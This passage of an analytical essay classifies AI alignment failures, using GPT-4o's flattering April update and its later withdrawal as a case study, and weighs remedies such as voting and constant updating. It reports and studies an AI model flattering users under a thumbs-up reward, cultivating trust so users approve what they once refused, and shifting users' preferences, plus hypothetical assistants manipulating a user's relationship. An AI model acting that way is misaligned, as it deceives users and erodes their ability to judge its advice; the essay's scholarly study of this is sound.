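*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protests as grief rather than a judgement about lost abilities. The posts suggest that both were involved. A designer who built her working routine around GPT-4o may want the same thing she wanted before, and object to having to find another way to get it. Attachment is a better candidate for preference change, because people can't miss a particular companion before they have met it. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which Skjuve and colleagues found that relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually.

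But someone who was lonely may have wanted a patient listener all along and found one in GPT-4o. To tell whether GPT-4o created that desire, researchers would have to know what the protesters wanted before they used it, and compare them with similar people who never did. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

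The labels therefore fit particular mismatches better than they fit the whole episode. The evidence supports a specification error in April and a value disagreement from August. Preference change may have helped cause the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it did. If it did, a model that flattered people helped create the attachment that later made its removal so contentious.

### Can developers solve the technical problem first?

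Calling the April update a specification error assumes that OpenAI could decide on its target separately from how it conveyed that target to the model. This assumption is doubtful if Gabriel is right to reject the "simple thesis" that developers could solve the technical problem first and load in any values later.

Gabriel points out that some moral theories resemble reinforcement learning because they aim to maximise a total. Act utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness. Other theories fit reinforcement learning less easily. If morality requires only that everyone has enough, there may be no total to maximise. If people have rights, some actions are wrong however much good they would do. He concludes that the methods developers use may influence which values they can encode.

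Suppose Ruth says that meat must never go in the pan she shares with Daniel. The developer turns this into a penalty of 20 points, and the assistant breaks the rule when a discount on sausages is worth 21. The developer then raises the penalty to a million points. Now even a one-in-10,000 chance that a sauce contains meat stock carries an expected penalty of 100 points, so the assistant stops ordering anything in a jar. Points can express Daniel's wish for cheap protein but not Ruth's rule, so this method favours him in their disagreement, even if the developer never meant to take a side.

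Gabriel states his conclusion cautiously and mentions technical work that might help, such as systems that choose from a top tier of good options instead of always pursuing the best one. He also thinks the simple thesis may survive as a design principle. Developers could try to build technology that is open to many values, but they would have to do so deliberately.

The division is compatible with his argument because it sorts failures and doesn't require developers to work in any particular order. Ruth's target was clear and the penalty misstated it, so the sausages in her pan are the result of a specification error even if no better method exists yet. His argument does show that the choice of method isn't neutral. A ChatGPT user can approve of an answer with a thumbs-up, but she can't use it to say that she would rather hear the truth over the next year. OpenAI's method of collecting feedback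 made her approval much easier to record than her wish for the truth.

### Conflict within one person

A user who enjoys flattery and also wants honest advice has conflicting desires. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post presenting AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit's ideas, argues that alignment proposals usually neglect such conflicts. It models a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, plus a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

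Kulveit thinks none of these is a safe target. If a man asks an assistant to make him more productive at work and it serves only that request, it might make him care less about his friends, family and art. If a woman asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner and the assistant serves the parts of her mind, it might calculate that she would leave him after years of reflection, and book somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

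One person can have conflicting wishes, which is a problem for the division into three kinds because it seems to allow a value disagreement within one person. Daniel, for example, wants bacon and also wants lower blood pressure. Such conflicts also make preference change harder to identify. If he orders fish for a week after each check-up and bacon for the rest of the year, he may have had both wishes all along, with each one stronger at different times.

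The usual ways of handling disagreement between people work less well within one person. We could ask Daniel which of his wishes he wants to prevail, but he may have conflicting wishes about that too. Kulveit adds that social choice theory usually assumes voters share a view of the world. He also says the research he knows neglects how preferences evolve. One commenter suggested that AI should just do what people say and avoid damage. Kulveit replied that understanding what people say takes a fairly complex model of what they mean, and that a strict ban on damage could forbid everything, since nearly any action risks some damage.

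The best reply is to accept that conflicts within a person resemble conflicts between people, but still treat them separately because the remedies differ. Daniel gets both the pleasure of the bacon and the risk to his health, and he has the authority to choose between them. He has no such authority over Ruth, and no one has to give his cravings a separate vote. The assistant should therefore ask him, preferably at a time he would choose for such decisions. This reply is weaker if the assistant can influence which of his wishes prevails, because his answer then partly reflects that influence.

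Organisations have inner conflicts too. OpenAI's tone team distrusted HH, but HH did well on the company's usage figures. Some of the conflicting parts were people, so the dispute could be called a value disagreement within the company. OpenAI's target was only as settled as the company's way of resolving such disputes, so it matters that the Model Spec was in writing.

### If preferences are the wrong target

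Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a general-purpose assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of these values can't be compared on a single scale. Preferences also change with time and context, and the standard theory of rational choice doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. They conclude that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

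The choice of target changes what counts as an error. Suppose every ChatGPT user had loved HH's flattery and kept loving it for years. HH would have been a success if the target were users' preferences, but it would still have failed if the target were the conduct of a good assistant, just as a doctor who gives false reassurances fails even the patients who enjoy them.

A defender of preferences could reply that people will negotiate according to their preferences, which will therefore still determine the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a judgement about a particular standard from what someone prefers all things considered. Daniel may enjoy flattery and still judge that a good assistant wouldn't offer it. That distinction seems right, but people will also push for standards that suit them, and a good meal assistant still has to know what people like to eat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues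 allow that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. They offer a research agenda and don't claim their argument is decisive.

The threefold division doesn't depend on who is right, because it applies whether the alignment target is a preference or a standard. Developers can convey a role's standards badly, people can dispute them, and the standards can change. "Preference change" would then need a broader name, such as "target change".

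### Remedies and what they do

A remedy for one kind of misalignment can fail to fix another or make it worse. The table compares six common remedies, and some of its entries are inferences rather than experimental findings.

| Remedy | Specification error | Value disagreement | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels | Reduces random slips, but not a consistent bias | Measures the split more exactly without resolving it | Mixes old and new views unless the labels have dates |
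| Write a fuller specification and fix it | Helps if the old one left something out | Imposes the writer's view unless people agreed to it | Goes out of date, or holds people to old views |
| Update constantly on recent feedback | Replaces stale data, but can repeat a bias | Follows whoever answered most recently | Tracks changes, including those the system caused |
| Hold a vote | May approve the fault | Can settle it if people accept the procedure | Records what people want on one day |
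| Give people separate systems | Copies the fault into each one | Works if choices don't affect others | Can serve old and new tastes, but may entrench either |
| Withdraw the system | Stops the harm while developers repair it | Favours those who wanted it gone | Doesn't undo the change, and may hurt people who rely on it |

Collecting more labels for a dispute measures the split more precisely but doesn't resolve it. For the 60/40 split over menus, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would only cut the margin of error from about ten percentage points to one. New labels can still be useful if they reveal a minority that the old sample missed, or if people also give their reasons.

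Keeping a written specification unchanged can fail even if nobody breaks its rules. *The Specification Trap* gives the example of an assistant that must get users' consent before it takes important actions. As the assistant becomes part of their lives, users come to trust it and so approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets the explicit approval the rule requires, but the people who wrote the rule never considered whether approval protects users when the assistant has cultivated their trust. Keeping the same wording would not solve this problem, and could also lead to lock-in.

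Constant updating avoids reliance on old wording, but the system can change the very preferences it is updated to match. Suppose users give the best ratings to a chatbot that is one point warmer than they are used to. Every month the developer makes it one point warmer, and the users get used to it. After six months the chatbot is six points warmer. Its ratings were excellent every month, but no one ever asked for that much warmth. *The Specification Trap* concludes that continual learning only turns a static trap into a moving one. That is too pessimistic about changes with other causes. Updating is dangerous when it gives the system an incentive to influence users' preferences, but if an illness changes Leo's appetite, his assistant should use his latest answers.

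Putting an engineering fault to a vote can make it look like something users approved. OpenAI's trial worked rather like a vote, and HH won. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring "democratic feedback". Those steps are reasonable if users want different tones, but they don't correct a badly weighted reward signal. OpenAI also promised to change its training, which addresses the fault more directly. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to research, fully dealing with flattery would take substantial changes in how developers build and train models.

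Withdrawing a model can quickly stop an error, but it can also start a dispute if people have come to rely on the model. In Lai's sample, about half of the posts that used words such as "forced" (16 of 31) also made claims about rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. That is too few posts to establish a cause, and people who already cared about rights may have chosen stronger words. Lai suggests letting users keep archives, use old models for longer, or carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions.

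### An order of questions

The following order is a synthesis of the arguments and evidence above, and no study has tested it.

1. *What was the target, whose was it, and when did they set it?* The best evidence is a record from before the trouble began. If the people entitled to set the target never agreed on it, the developer should go straight to the last question.
2. *Did the objective, data or rules reward something that the target excludes?* If so, there is a specification error to repair. If they were sound and the system learned to pursue something else, the fault is one of inner alignment.
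3. *Do the same people now want something different, and did the system help to change them?* Answering this takes dated records and, ideally, a comparison with people who didn't use the system.
4. *What conflict would remain if everyone had the facts and the system worked as intended?* People may be able to use separate systems. Otherwise they need a procedure that they can accept, including for any dispute about whether earlier or later preferences should count.

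Looking for errors early makes the later answers more reliable. A survey taken the weekend HH was flattering users would have measured their irritation with a faulty model, and revealed little about how warm they wanted a good one to be. The question of whether the system has changed people's preferences comes before any vote, because a vote counts whatever people want that day, even if the system led them to want it.

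The Model Spec shows what behavior OpenAI was aiming for in the April update, and OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal probably explains what went wrong. Nobody has the records to tell how far GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, so OpenAI had to decide whether to keep the model without knowing whether the model had helped create the demand for it.

This order suits problems that leave time to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, but a developer who receives such reports should restrict the system before classifying the failure. OpenAI did this when it began to withdraw HH before working out what went wrong.
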